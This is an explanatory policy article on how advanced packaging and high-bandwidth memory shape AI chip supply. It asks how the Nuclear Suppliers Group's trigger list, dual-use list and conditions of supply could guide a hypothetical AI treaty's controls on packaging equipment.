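# The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger and dual-use lists as a model for controlling AI chip packaging

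## How is an AI chip packaged, and why compare that with nuclear supply?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a body of 48 governments that apply common, non-binding guidelines to their nuclear and nuclear-related exports. Over decades, its members have sorted these goods into two lists. The trigger list covers items made especially for nuclear use, which only states under international safeguards may receive. The dual-use list covers industrial items with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. It defines them mostly by technical parameters, and governments license each sale according to its end use. Negotiators of an AI treaty (a hypothetical agreement among states to limit or monitor advanced AI) would have to sort the parts and machines used to package AI chips in a similar way, deciding which to control strictly, which to license by use and which to leave alone.

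Packaging is the stage of chipmaking that begins once a factory has finished the circuits on a silicon wafer. For a simple chip, this means cutting the wafer into pieces, called dies, and giving each die a protective case and electrical contacts. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together in one package. A typical package holds one or two large processor dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data.

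### Why the memory has to be so close

People usually rate AI chips by how many calculations they can do in a second, but the processor sits idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out how expensive this idling becomes in a data centre with 100,000 such chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares the chip to a factory in which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall" in 1994, when processor speeds were already improving much faster than memory speeds.

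Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 3 terabytes a second, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025). At that rate it can read its whole memory about 37 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. This limits how fast a large language model can produce text, because the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again for each small piece. Serving many users at once lets them share each pass through the parameters, but doesn't remove the limit. Nvidia's later B200 raised the rate to 8 terabytes a second by drawing on eight HBM stacks.

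HBM gets most of its speed from its many data lines. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that, according to the memory maker SK hynix, a stack of HBM3E, the previous generation, moves 1,024 gigabytes a second over 1,024 lines, while a stack of HBM4 moves 2,048 gigabytes a second over 2,048 lines. Each line carries one gigabyte a second in both cases, so the doubling came from adding lines. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many separate wires to each stack, but silicon does if the distance is short. This is why packaging, once a finishing step, now helps determine how fast an AI chip runs.

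### From memory wafer to memory stack

HBM starts out as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Applied Materials' *HBM* counts around 19 materials steps beyond the roughly 700 steps needed for conventional DRAM. This count comes from a toolmaker and covers only the materials work, but it suggests that an HBM plant is mostly a DRAM plant with some additions.

Most of the additions are for through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that pass through a die so that the dies in a stack can exchange data and draw power. A plasma etcher cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon. Deposition machines line each hole with an insulator, a barrier layer and a thin "seed" layer of copper, and an electroplating machine fills the rest with copper. Silicon Semiconductor's *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* stresses that the copper must contain no voids. A polishing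 machine then removes the excess metal and flattens the surface, a process called chemical mechanical planarization. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, describe plating equipment that fills holes less than 3 microns across and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. SK hynix's HBM4 has over 20,000 TSVs on a part measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres.

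At this point the holes stop partway through the wafer, so the next machine, a grinder, removes silicon from the back. HBM dies end up about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM, by An and Zhao's figure. A wafer that thin can't support itself, so a temporary bonder fixes it to a stiff carrier before thinning and a debonder separates the two afterwards. If the operator misjudges the depth of the vias, the wheel grinds into copper, according to Rick Reed of the packaging firm Amkor in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing*. The copper causes leakage in the silicon and spreads from the wheel to later wafers. Thin dies also warp, so manufacturers deposit extra films to pull them flat.

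A dicing machine cuts the thinned wafer into dies. A bonder, a machine that aligns and joins chips or wafers, then stacks the memory dies on a base die, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Tiny bumps of solder (microbumps) connect the layers electrically. The three main producers do this in two ways, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression, in which the bonder presses each die down with heat and a non-conductive film fills the gaps between dies. SK hynix uses mass reflow, which heats the stack to melt the solder, and fills the gaps with a moulded resin. SK hynix's own comparison, which probably favours its method slightly, found that the film carries heat away better than the resin but copes less well with warped dies.

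Hybrid bonding, which may replace both, uses no solder. The bonder places the dies at room temperature, and an oven then heats them above 200°C until the insulating surfaces fuse and copper joins directly to copper. With no bumps between the layers, more dies fit into the same height, and SK hynix presents the method as its way to reach stacks of 20 or more. The surfaces must also be extremely flat, which makes the polishing machines more important. As of August 2026, An and Zhao still described hybrid bonding as the industry's next step and microbumps as the standard in leading HBM.

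A tester checks each stack before it leaves the memory maker, partly because one faulty stack can waste the expensive package around it. At the time of its talk, SK hynix was producing HBM4 stacks of 12 memory dies and was still qualifying stacks of 16.

### Joining memory and processor

The processor dies come from a different plant, usually one owned by the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a processor die leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be on hand by then, so two supply chains that have run separately for months meet at the packaging plant.

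TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is the most widely used process for joining the processor and memory. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes its main variant in detail. It begins with the interposer, a thin layer of wiring that will connect the two. The interposer is silicon but has no transistors. Its maker forms TSVs in a blank wafer, using the same kinds of etching, deposition and plating machines as a memory plant. A lithography machine, which projects patterns of light onto a light-sensitive coating, then marks out the wiring layer by layer, and further plating adds small copper pillars with solder caps.

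The "chip-on-wafer" half comes next. A flip-chip bonder sets tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer's contacts, and a reflow oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Resin fills the spaces underneath, and a second application encases the dies from above. Workers then turn the assembly over, and a grinder thins the back of the interposer to around 100 microns, exposing the ends of its TSVs.

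In the "on-substrate" half, the packager adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side and cuts the wafer into individual packages. Another flip-chip bonder mounts each package on a substrate, the small board that connects it to the circuit board below. The packages then go through final testing.

The basic design has stayed the same since 2023, but the packages have grown. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that TSMC now mass-produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the size of a reticle (the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once), and that more than 98 percent of them work. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes the high cost of a silicon interposer to its size, since it must be large enough to hold every die. Intel's rival process, EMIB, avoids the full-size interposer by embedding small silicon bridges in the substrate, only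 where two dies need to exchange data. Intel is preparing one version, EMIB-T, for high-volume production to supply customers in 2027, and TSMC is reportedly working on a similar approach. A control list that named only interposers would not cover packages that use bridges instead.

### Why packaging attracts attention

Most of the machines in this sequence are ordinary. Memory and packaging plants both use etchers, platers, polishers and grinders, and several of these do much the same work in making chips unrelated to AI. Some of the products, however, go mainly into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that four designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. The plants that make those dies also make smartphone chips, so a strict control on processor production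 would affect many companies outside AI, while a control on HBM would affect few.

These figures are estimates, because Epoch AI had to infer chip volumes from company revenues and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Such errors could hardly account for the gap between 90 percent and 12 percent. A more serious limitation is that CoWoS is one company's process, so the CoWoS figure shows how much of TSMC's packaging lines AI uses but is much weaker evidence about advanced packaging in general.

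Nearly every leading AI chip, in turn, depends on these inputs. CSIS describes HBM joined to a processor by CoWoS as the "basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips". Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Tesla, Microsoft and Huawei among the companies whose chips use HBM. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, with packaging accounting for another 15 percent. In September 2026, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* reported that CoWoS capacity was still in short supply.

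Cerebras, an American company that makes a single processor out of a whole wafer, is an exception. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory on the same piece of silicon as its computing cores and reads it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 2,000 times the B200's rate, without relying on HBM for that speed. A treaty that recognised AI chips only by their HBM could miss such a design, but it could still be detected because it is made in an advanced processor plant.

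The most important point for a treaty is that even if a state secretly made processor dies, they would be of little use without HBM and a packaging line, and only a handful of companies supply either. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think an undeclared die plant is infeasible today for frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex to conceal, but they expect this barrier to weaken if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

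Huawei's case supports the point but also shows its limits. The company can get advanced processor dies made in China, but AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that it still relied mainly on Samsung HBM that it had stockpiled before American export restrictions took effect. The stockpile was large enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Chinese memory makers were meanwhile working on their own HBM. Controlling a scarce component therefore delays a buyer, and the length of the delay depends on how much the buyer has already stockpiled.

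The nuclear comparison is worth trying because nuclear suppliers faced a similar production chain. Some items had essentially one purpose and others were common in ordinary factories, so the suppliers treated the two groups differently.

### What kind of treaty

No treaty limits or monitors large-scale AI, so this comparison assumes one whose members do so and, to make that credible, watch over the production of AI chips, including memory and packaging. The closest model is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest AI training runs, supervise medium-sized ones, gather AI chips into declared facilities and track every new chip from the factory onwards.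 A milder treaty could still need this tracking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also bases verification on accounting for AI chips, whatever rules the parties settle on, and concentrates on uses that involve thousands of them. Scher and colleagues cite the NSG as a precedent for restricting transfers, but they leave the definition of "relevant hardware" to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. Sorting packaging items into tiers for such an annex therefore means applying the NSG's published criteria to new goods, not summarizing an existing proposal.

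## What puts an item on the nuclear trigger list, and what follows from it?

The NSG's stricter list goes back to the phrase "especially designed or prepared" in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970. Under Article III.2, parties may export nuclear material for peaceful purposes to non-nuclear-weapon states, meaning all states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, only under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts such material to weapons. The same rule covers equipment and other materials especially designed or prepared for making, processing or using special fissionable material, which means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium contains a larger share of the isotopes 235 or 233 than natural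 uranium does.

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared" (EDP). A reactor vessel clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a pump that would work equally well in a reactor or a chemical plant does. The uncertainty also affected trade, because a government that read the phrase broadly could lose orders to one that read it narrowly.

### Two groups of suppliers

Fifteen supplier states took up the problem at informal meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. The Zangger Committee (2026), as the group became known, describes its original task as agreeing on what EDP meant and on export conditions that kept commercial competition fair. In 1972 its members reached consensus on two memoranda, one for nuclear material and one for equipment and other materials, and the IAEA published them in September 1974. Together they became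 the first trigger list, so called because exporting a listed item "triggers" a requirement for safeguards.

The Committee's decisions have never legally bound its members. Each member told the others, in an exchange of notes, that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. According to a history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), members also agreed to send one another confidential reports every April on their exports or licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT.

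The members defined EDP item by item in an annex that has grown ever since. They added plants for heavy water (a form of water that some reactors need) in 1978. In 1984 they expanded the entries on gas centrifuges to catch up with a decade of technical progress. The largest expansion, in 1994, added detailed equipment lists for laser, plasma, electromagnetic and other ways of enriching uranium. The phrase in the treaty stayed the same throughout, but specialists had to work constantly on the list of items it covered.

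In May 1974 India, which had never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The NSG's background paper, whose latest version is the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the test as proof that states could misuse technology transferred for peaceful ends. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to tighten the terms of supply. France, a major exporter, did not join the NPT until 1992, so a group limited to NPT parties would have excluded it.

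The London group, which became the NSG, had 15 members when it finished its first guidelines. *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) dates them to September 1977 and their release to early 1978. The suppliers broadly accepted the Zangger list and added requirements of their own. Among these, VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* mentions physical protection of nuclear materials and facilities, and controls on passing items on to third countries. The NSG's guidelines also cover technology such as reactor designs. Tropepi (2026), speaking on behalf of the NSG's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, pointed out that Article III.2 doesn't.

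Under the early rules, a buyer needed safeguards on the equipment it imported and on the material that passed through it, but could still run a second, uninspected plant with equipment from elsewhere. After more than a decade of inactivity, the NSG closed this large gap at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992. Members agreed to supply trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA verification of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. (They made an exception for India in 2008.) A comparable rule in an AI treaty would make a shipment of memory depend on inspection of all the buyer's declared AI facilities, not only the one that receives it.

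The NSG has more than tripled its membership since the 1970s. A new member should be able to supply or tranship listed items, have working export controls, and belong to the NPT or an equivalent agreement. India and Pakistan have both applied, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, says they were rejected because they are not in the NPT. The group has no formal secretariat and decides by consensus, so any one member can block changes that would weaken the common standard as well as changes that would improve it. The group doesn't vote on individual sales, and each government issues or refuses licences under its own law.

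### The test for listing an item

When members consider an item for the trigger list, they mainly ask whether it is "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. This test, as worded in the background paper that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, closely follows Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the practical guidance is in two annexes. Annex A lists the broad categories: nuclear material, reactors, certain materials for reactors, and plants and equipment for reprocessing, fuel fabrication, isotope separation, heavy water production and conversion. Annex B describes individual items within these categories, often with explanatory notes.

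The background paper calls this list "illustrative", meaning that its entries are examples of EDP items, so an exporter can't assume that a purpose-built component is uncontrolled because no entry mentions it. The reactor section, for example, first sets a boundary based on function, which includes whatever is inside or directly attached to the reactor vessel, controls the core's power, or contains the primary coolant. Annex B then names particular items within that boundary, such as vessels, control rods and coolant pumps, and governments keep the right to apply the guidelines to others. A new type of reactor part could therefore be controlled before anyone has written an entry for it. The dual-use list, by contrast, is "definitive" and covers only what its entries describe.

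Many Annex B entries combine the purpose of a design with measurable properties. One example is the high-voltage power supply for electromagnetic enrichment, listed in the 2016 revision of the guidelines, which appeared as the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). The enrichment machine turns uranium into charged atoms (ions), and the power supply accelerates them into a beam that passes through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions curve more tightly than the heavier uranium-238 ions, so collectors can catch them separately.

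To fall within the entry, the supply has to be especially designed or prepared for ion sources. It must also be able to deliver at least 20,000 volts and at least 1 ampere in continuous operation, and hold its voltage steady to better than 0.01 percent over eight hours. The steadiness has a physical reason. For ions of equal charge in a fixed magnetic field, the radius *r* of the path depends on mass *m* and accelerating voltage *V*:

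*r* ∝ √(*mV*)

Uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than uranium-235, so the radius of its path is about 0.6 percent larger. A voltage change of 0.01 percent alters the radius by only 0.005 percent, less than a hundredth of that difference. If the voltage supply were much less stable, each isotope's beam would drift into the other's collector.

The entry's numerical limits exclude weaker or less stable equipment that would matter little for enrichment. Its purpose requirement also excludes a power supply that has the same performance but that its maker developed for another industry, although the dual-use list has entries for comparable supplies.

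Not every entry has this form. The entry for lasers in uranium enrichment gives no values and covers lasers especially designed or prepared to separate uranium isotopes. The entry for infrared analysers in heavy water plants specifies what they can measure and doesn't mention design purpose. For many items in between, the properties are evidence of the purpose. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in several enrichment processes, corrodes many metals, so the notes list materials that resist it, including aluminium and alloys with at least 60 percent nickel. Tubes for reactor fuel are made of zirconium that typically contains less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium, because hafnium absorbs the neutrons that a reactor needs. Few buyers outside the nuclear industry would pay to remove the hafnium.

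### What the recipient has to accept

A listing takes effect only through the conditions of supply, which are what a recipient must accept or promise before a listed item may be exported. The latest version of the guidelines is INFCIRC/254/Rev.15/Part 1, which the IAEA published on 21 April 2026. The details below come from the 2016 revision, which has the main conditions in the same order as an outline that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in May 2026. Members agreed amendments to individual list entries at their meetings from 2023 to 2025.

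The first condition is an assurance of peaceful use from the recipient's government. A promise from the company buying the equipment isn't enough. The assurance must explicitly exclude any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. The word "any" prevents a state from reserving the right to explode a device for mining or excavation, which matters because India had described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

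The next condition is physical protection against theft and unauthorised use. The recipient's government is responsible for it, but supplier and recipient agree on the level of protection, in line with IAEA recommendations, and on who is responsible during transport. This condition is there because thieves could take material even from a state that intends to keep its promises.

To receive a trigger-list item, a state must already have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA, covering nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. If that agreement ends, the IAEA's 2016 text requires the state to conclude another that covers at least the supplied items and what they have helped to produce. If the IAEA finds that it can no longer apply safeguards, the text calls for supplier and recipient to work out other means of verification, and for a recipient that rejects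 them to return the items if the supplier asks. Suppliers may waive the full-scope condition only in exceptional cases, when a transfer is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility and that facility is under safeguards.

Controls on retransfer extend these promises beyond the first buyer. A recipient passing an item on must obtain the same assurances from the next recipient. This also applies to listed items that come out of a supplied plant or that the recipient makes using supplied technology, such as equipment copied from an imported plant's design. The original supplier must also consent to retransfers of the most sensitive goods, such as enrichment plants, heavy water and material usable in weapons. For other listed items, its consent is required if the state re-exporting them doesn't demand full-scope safeguards from its own customers.

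Even a buyer that meets all these conditions has no right to the item. Under the non-proliferation principle, which the NSG adopted in 1994, a supplier should authorise a transfer only if satisfied that it won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The current wording also covers diversion to nuclear terrorism. The principle is meant for states that have signed the required agreements but may not intend to honour them. It also leaves much to the supplier's judgement, so a rejected buyer could reasonably suspect commercial or political motives.

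The NSG presents such refusals as rare. In its background paper (the IAEA's 2026 edition), it attributes almost all of them to unsafeguarded nuclear programmes and says suppliers have refused few NPT parties. The paper gives no figures and the suppliers are describing their own conduct, so this is weak evidence that they treat buyers equally. But the claim fits the formal design, under which a state that accepts the conditions can normally expect to buy.

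If a recipient breaks its undertakings, suppliers should consult and may suspend or end transfers. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has failed to comply, the NSG holds an extraordinary meeting within a month. The NSG can't impose a supply cutoff, so that decision still rests with national governments or the United Nations Security Council.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Some items on the trigger list bring a state much closer to a weapon than others. A reactor's fuel-loading machine and a centrifuge enrichment plant can both pass the EDP test, but the plant could make the explosive material for a weapon. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, weapons usually need around 90 percent, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce either. Reprocessing plants raise a similar concern because they separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Paragraph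 6 of the guidelines therefore calls for restraint in supplying both kinds of plant, along with their equipment and technology.

A recipient has to meet six criteria, which suppliers agreed in 2011:

- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It isn't the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding of a serious safeguards breach, or of certain other open questions about its compliance.
- It follows the NSG guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the Security Council.
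- It has an agreement with the supplier's government on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
- It has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the international safety conventions.

Here the recipient should have an Additional Protocol in force as well as full-scope safeguards. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities. Until the protocol is in force, a regional system of accounting and control that the IAEA's board has approved can serve instead. This alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear material through a joint agency. Suppliers should consult the other NSG members before transfers begin, and should encourage the recipient to accept a plant with foreign or multinational participation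 instead of a purely national one.

Paragraph 7 adds special arrangements for enrichment. Suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that the recipient won't use the plant, or any other plant based on the same technology, to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent. They should also try to design the plant so that exceeding 20 percent is as difficult as practicable. If the technology was proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, they should avoid sharing the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment, and should supply the equipment under terms that prevent copying. People in the field call this a "black box" sale. The customer can run the machines and gets the information needed for safety and regulation, but doesn't learn how to make them.

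The rules are somewhat looser for newer enrichment methods. Companies or states may develop them together and share the knowledge among partners, but the black-box terms apply to transfers of the resulting equipment before anyone deploys a prototype. Members review these arrangements every five years. Tropepi reported that the review they endorsed in 2024 found no need to change the provision on new technologies.

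While the EDP test identifies items made for nuclear use, the stricter tier in paragraphs 6 and 7 singles out items that would let a state produce weapons material, especially those that would let it build more plants without help. An AI treaty could similarly distinguish between supplying finished memory stacks and supplying the machines and know-how to make them, because a working production line can keep producing stacks after a stockpile like Huawei's runs out.

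### The trouble with judging purpose

A test of design purpose does not cover ordinary pumps and power supplies, so the trigger list doesn't interfere with much of industry. The test is also hard to avoid through small changes in performance. If a maker lowers one value of a uranium enrichment machine to just below a published figure, the machine still has the same purpose, and an illustrative list gives a government grounds to control it.

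The drawback is that the maker knows a product's purpose best and has a reason to call it general equipment if that makes it easier to sell. A customs officer usually sees only the object and its papers. Measurable properties help mainly when a product must be physically different for nuclear use, as with hafnium-free zirconium.

Much of the equipment for producing heavy water is common in the chemical and petroleum industries, though suppliers generally build it to order. According to the notes in the IAEA's 2016 text, items that aren't individually "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) can form a system that is. A buyer could order the parts separately, and the EDP system would exist only after assembly. Advanced packaging presents the same difficulty, since most of its machines are ordinary.

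The trigger list's first general note is meant to stop exporters from defeating the controls by sending an item as component parts. In 2016, nearly four decades after the first guidelines appeared, the note still committed governments to "seek a workable definition" of component parts that all suppliers could use. Until they find one, two governments may reach different conclusions about whether the same parts are controlled.

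Equipment that separates isotopes of elements other than uranium, for medicine or research, can closely resemble equipment for enriching uranium. The NSG has asked members to review their rules for such work and to recognise that some of it needs essentially the same protection as uranium enrichment, so in those cases the equipment's capability matters more than its stated purpose.

For some materials, the suppliers look at the buyer's intended use instead. Graphite above a certain purity and density falls under the trigger list if it is for a nuclear reactor, and the exporting government decides whether it is. In November 2025, the Zangger Committee similarly clarified that controls on heavy water and deuterium, the form of hydrogen it contains, apply only to exports for reactor use. This approach spares other industries, but it relies on the buyer's intentions rather than the maker's, and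 the buyer can misstate them or change them later.

The purpose test failed most seriously with goods that were never on the trigger list. Evidence from the early 1990s showed that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought industrial equipment that the guidelines did not cover and used it to make trigger-list items for a secret weapons programme. Suppliers could have judged the equipment's design purpose correctly and still sold it, because the machines were ordinary industrial goods. NSG members responded at their 1992 Warsaw meeting with a second set of guidelines for such equipment.

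## How does the dual-use list use technical parameters and end-use conditions?

The suppliers who met in Warsaw in 1992 could not address purchases like Iraq's by extending the trigger list. Dual-use items can't meet the EDP test, as the background paper the IAEA circulated in May 2026 points out, so they also fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. Ordinary factories routinely buy machine tools, furnaces and vacuum pumps, so demanding full-scope safeguards before shipping any of these would have disrupted a great deal of non-nuclear trade.

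At the NPT's 1990 review conference, the committee on Article III also recommended that states coordinate their controls on goods that the article doesn't mention but that matter for proliferation. NSG members adopted the new guidelines along with a framework for consulting about such goods and a procedure for notifying one another of refused sales. The IAEA published the new guidelines as Part 2 of the document that already contained the trigger-list guidelines, which became Part 1. According to VERTIC, the first dual-use list had about 65 items.

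### What gets onto the list

According to the IAEA's background paper, members word the entries narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". The paper defines neither word. "Significant" probably comes from the 1992 decision, which concerned items that could make a "significant contribution" to a nuclear explosive activity or to fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. Judging by the entries, an item seems to be "controllable" if an exporter and a licensing officer can both tell whether a product is covered, and if requiring a licence for it wouldn't delay too much harmless trade.

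Many of the exemptions fit this reading. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) control beryllium metal and its compounds but exempt emeralds and aquamarines, which are beryllium minerals. The entry for robots excludes those designed for non-nuclear industrial work such as spray-painting cars, and the entry for induction furnaces excludes those designed for processing semiconductor wafers. The carbon dioxide lasers usually used in industry for cutting and welding are not controlled because, according to a note, they emit either a continuous beam or pulses longer than the entry's limit.

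The dual-use list is exhaustive, so it does not require a licence for a product that matches no entry, however similar the product is to a listed one. This gives companies a clear answer, which they can usually get from a data sheet without knowing how anyone intends to use the product. However, a new kind of equipment stays off the list until 48 governments agree on the wording and numbers for an entry.

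Most entries rest on control parameters, measurable properties whose values decide whether an item needs a licence. A few name a substance outright, and under a general note an entry without specifications covers every variety of the item. Others still depend on design purpose, such as the one for control units "specially designed" for listed robots. A parameter can also be a formula. For coordinate measuring machines with three or more axes, which factories use to check the dimensions of finished parts, the limit on measuring error is

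*E* ≤ 1.7 + *L*/800 micrometres,

where *L* is the measured length in millimetres. A machine with an error of 2.1 micrometres over a length of 400 millimetres falls within the entry, because the limit at that length is 2.2. One with an error of 2.1 micrometres over 200 millimetres doesn't qualify at that length, where the limit is 1.95. But the entry applies to any machine that meets the limit somewhere in its operating range, so the maker can't pick a convenient length to report.

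### The machine-tool entry

Entry 1.B.2 covers machine tools that remove or cut metals, ceramics or composites and that, according to the manufacturer's specifications, can be fitted with electronics for "contouring control" in at least two axes. Contouring control means coordinating the machine's movements along more than one axis at once so that it can follow a curve. A machine shipped without the electronics is still covered if the specifications show that a buyer could add them.

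The entry sets different limits for different kinds of machine. Positioning accuracy measures error in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so a smaller number means a more accurate machine.

| Type of machine | Accuracy limit, along any linear axis | Other features that put it on the list | Accuracy at which the builder of an unlisted machine should reaffirm the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, for diameters above 35 mm | Better than 6 µm | None | 8 µm or better |
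| Milling | Better than 6 µm | Two or more contouring rotary axes, or five or more axes that move in coordination | 8 µm or better |
| Grinding | Better than 4 µm | Same as for milling | 6 µm or better |
| Electrical discharge machining, non-wire type | None | Two or more contouring rotary axes that move in coordination | None |

A machine tool can therefore be listed for reasons other than its accuracy. A milling machine with five coordinated axes needs a licence even if its accuracy is poor, and the control on electrical discharge machines, which erode metal with sparks, depends only on the number of rotary axes. If a machine can do two or more of turning, milling and grinding, the exporter has to check it against the limits for each.

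The figures need an agreed test method because a machine's measured accuracy can vary with its temperature, its speed and the direction from which it approaches a position. The entry specifies the 1988 edition of an international standard, ISO 230/2, and the guidelines add further conditions. The machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same surrounding temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. During those 12 hours, the machine's slides must keep moving as they will in the test. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be, so a machine near the 6-micrometre limit needs equipment accurate to 1.5 micrometres or better. The tester moves each axis step by step from one end of its travel to the other, normally at the machine's fastest speed, with the other axes held at mid-travel. Any device or software that corrects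 the machine's errors must be in place if it will ship with the machine.

Testing every machine in this way would be slow, so a builder may instead give the national authorities a figure for a whole model, if they accept it. The builder selects five machines of the model, measures each linear axis under the standard, and averages the five results for that axis. Suppose the results for one axis of a milling machine are 5.8, 6.3, 6.1, 6.4 and 5.9 micrometres. The average is 6.1, which is above the 6-micrometre threshold, so this axis doesn't put the model on the list, even though two of the five machines measured below 6. Averaging gives every machine of the model the same status, but it lets a few slightly better ones through.

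Governments would still monitor the imaginary model. If an unlisted milling or turning machine has an axis with a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better, or 6 micrometres for a grinding machine, governments should require its builder to reaffirm the figure every 18 months. Builders improve their products gradually, so a model that was just outside the limit when it went on sale may later fall within it under the same name. The reaffirmation rule lets governments track products near the limit for which the list itself doesn't require a licence. A treaty entry for bonders could include a similar rule.

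A weakness of the procedure is that the builder chooses the five machines and makes the measurements. The authorities can reject the figure, but the guidelines don't include a method for checking it.

Several exemptions remove machines that are accurate but of limited use. The entry doesn't cover machines "limited to" making gears, crankshafts or camshafts, tools or cutters, or extruder worms (the screws that push material through an extruder). It also excludes certain small lathes that only work on bars fed through them, some small cylindrical grinders, and very large milling machines whose accuracy along the longest axis is worse than 30 micrometres. These exemptions depend on what the machine can physically make, so a general machine isn't exempt just because its buyer promises to make only gears.

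Entry 1.B.2 also has rules for counting a machine tool's axes. A rotary axis counts even if it turns through less than a full circle, but a second rotary axis parallel to the main one doesn't add to the total, and neither does the mechanism that reshapes a grinding wheel. The entry covers hexapods, which move the tool with a set of adjustable legs, if they have five or more axes, although none of these rotates. A machine tool that entry 1.B.2 doesn't cover can still fall under the entry for measuring machines if it measures accurately enough. Entry 1.B.2 is long and rather tedious for one familiar type of equipment, and most of it defines terms rather than setting limits.

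The figures are current. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) updated the dual-use list in July 2025, but its May 2026 presentation lists only one change from that year, to turboexpanders (machines that cool gas by letting it expand). The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the EU's adoption of the July 2024 version, lists no changes to the machine tool and frequency changer entries that the EU takes from the NSG.

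### One product on two lists

A frequency changer takes in electricity and supplies it at a different frequency, which lets a motor run at a chosen speed. It is common industrial equipment. Under entry 3.A.1 of the dual-use list, a frequency changer or generator needs a licence if it is usable as a motor drive and has all of these characteristics:

- an output in several phases with a power of 40 volt-amperes or more;
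- operation at 600 hertz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2 percent.

The entry starts at 600 hertz, at least ten times the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity. At 600 hertz, control to 0.2 percent means holding the frequency to within 1.2 hertz. A product has to meet all three conditions to be covered, while a milling machine needs only one of three features.

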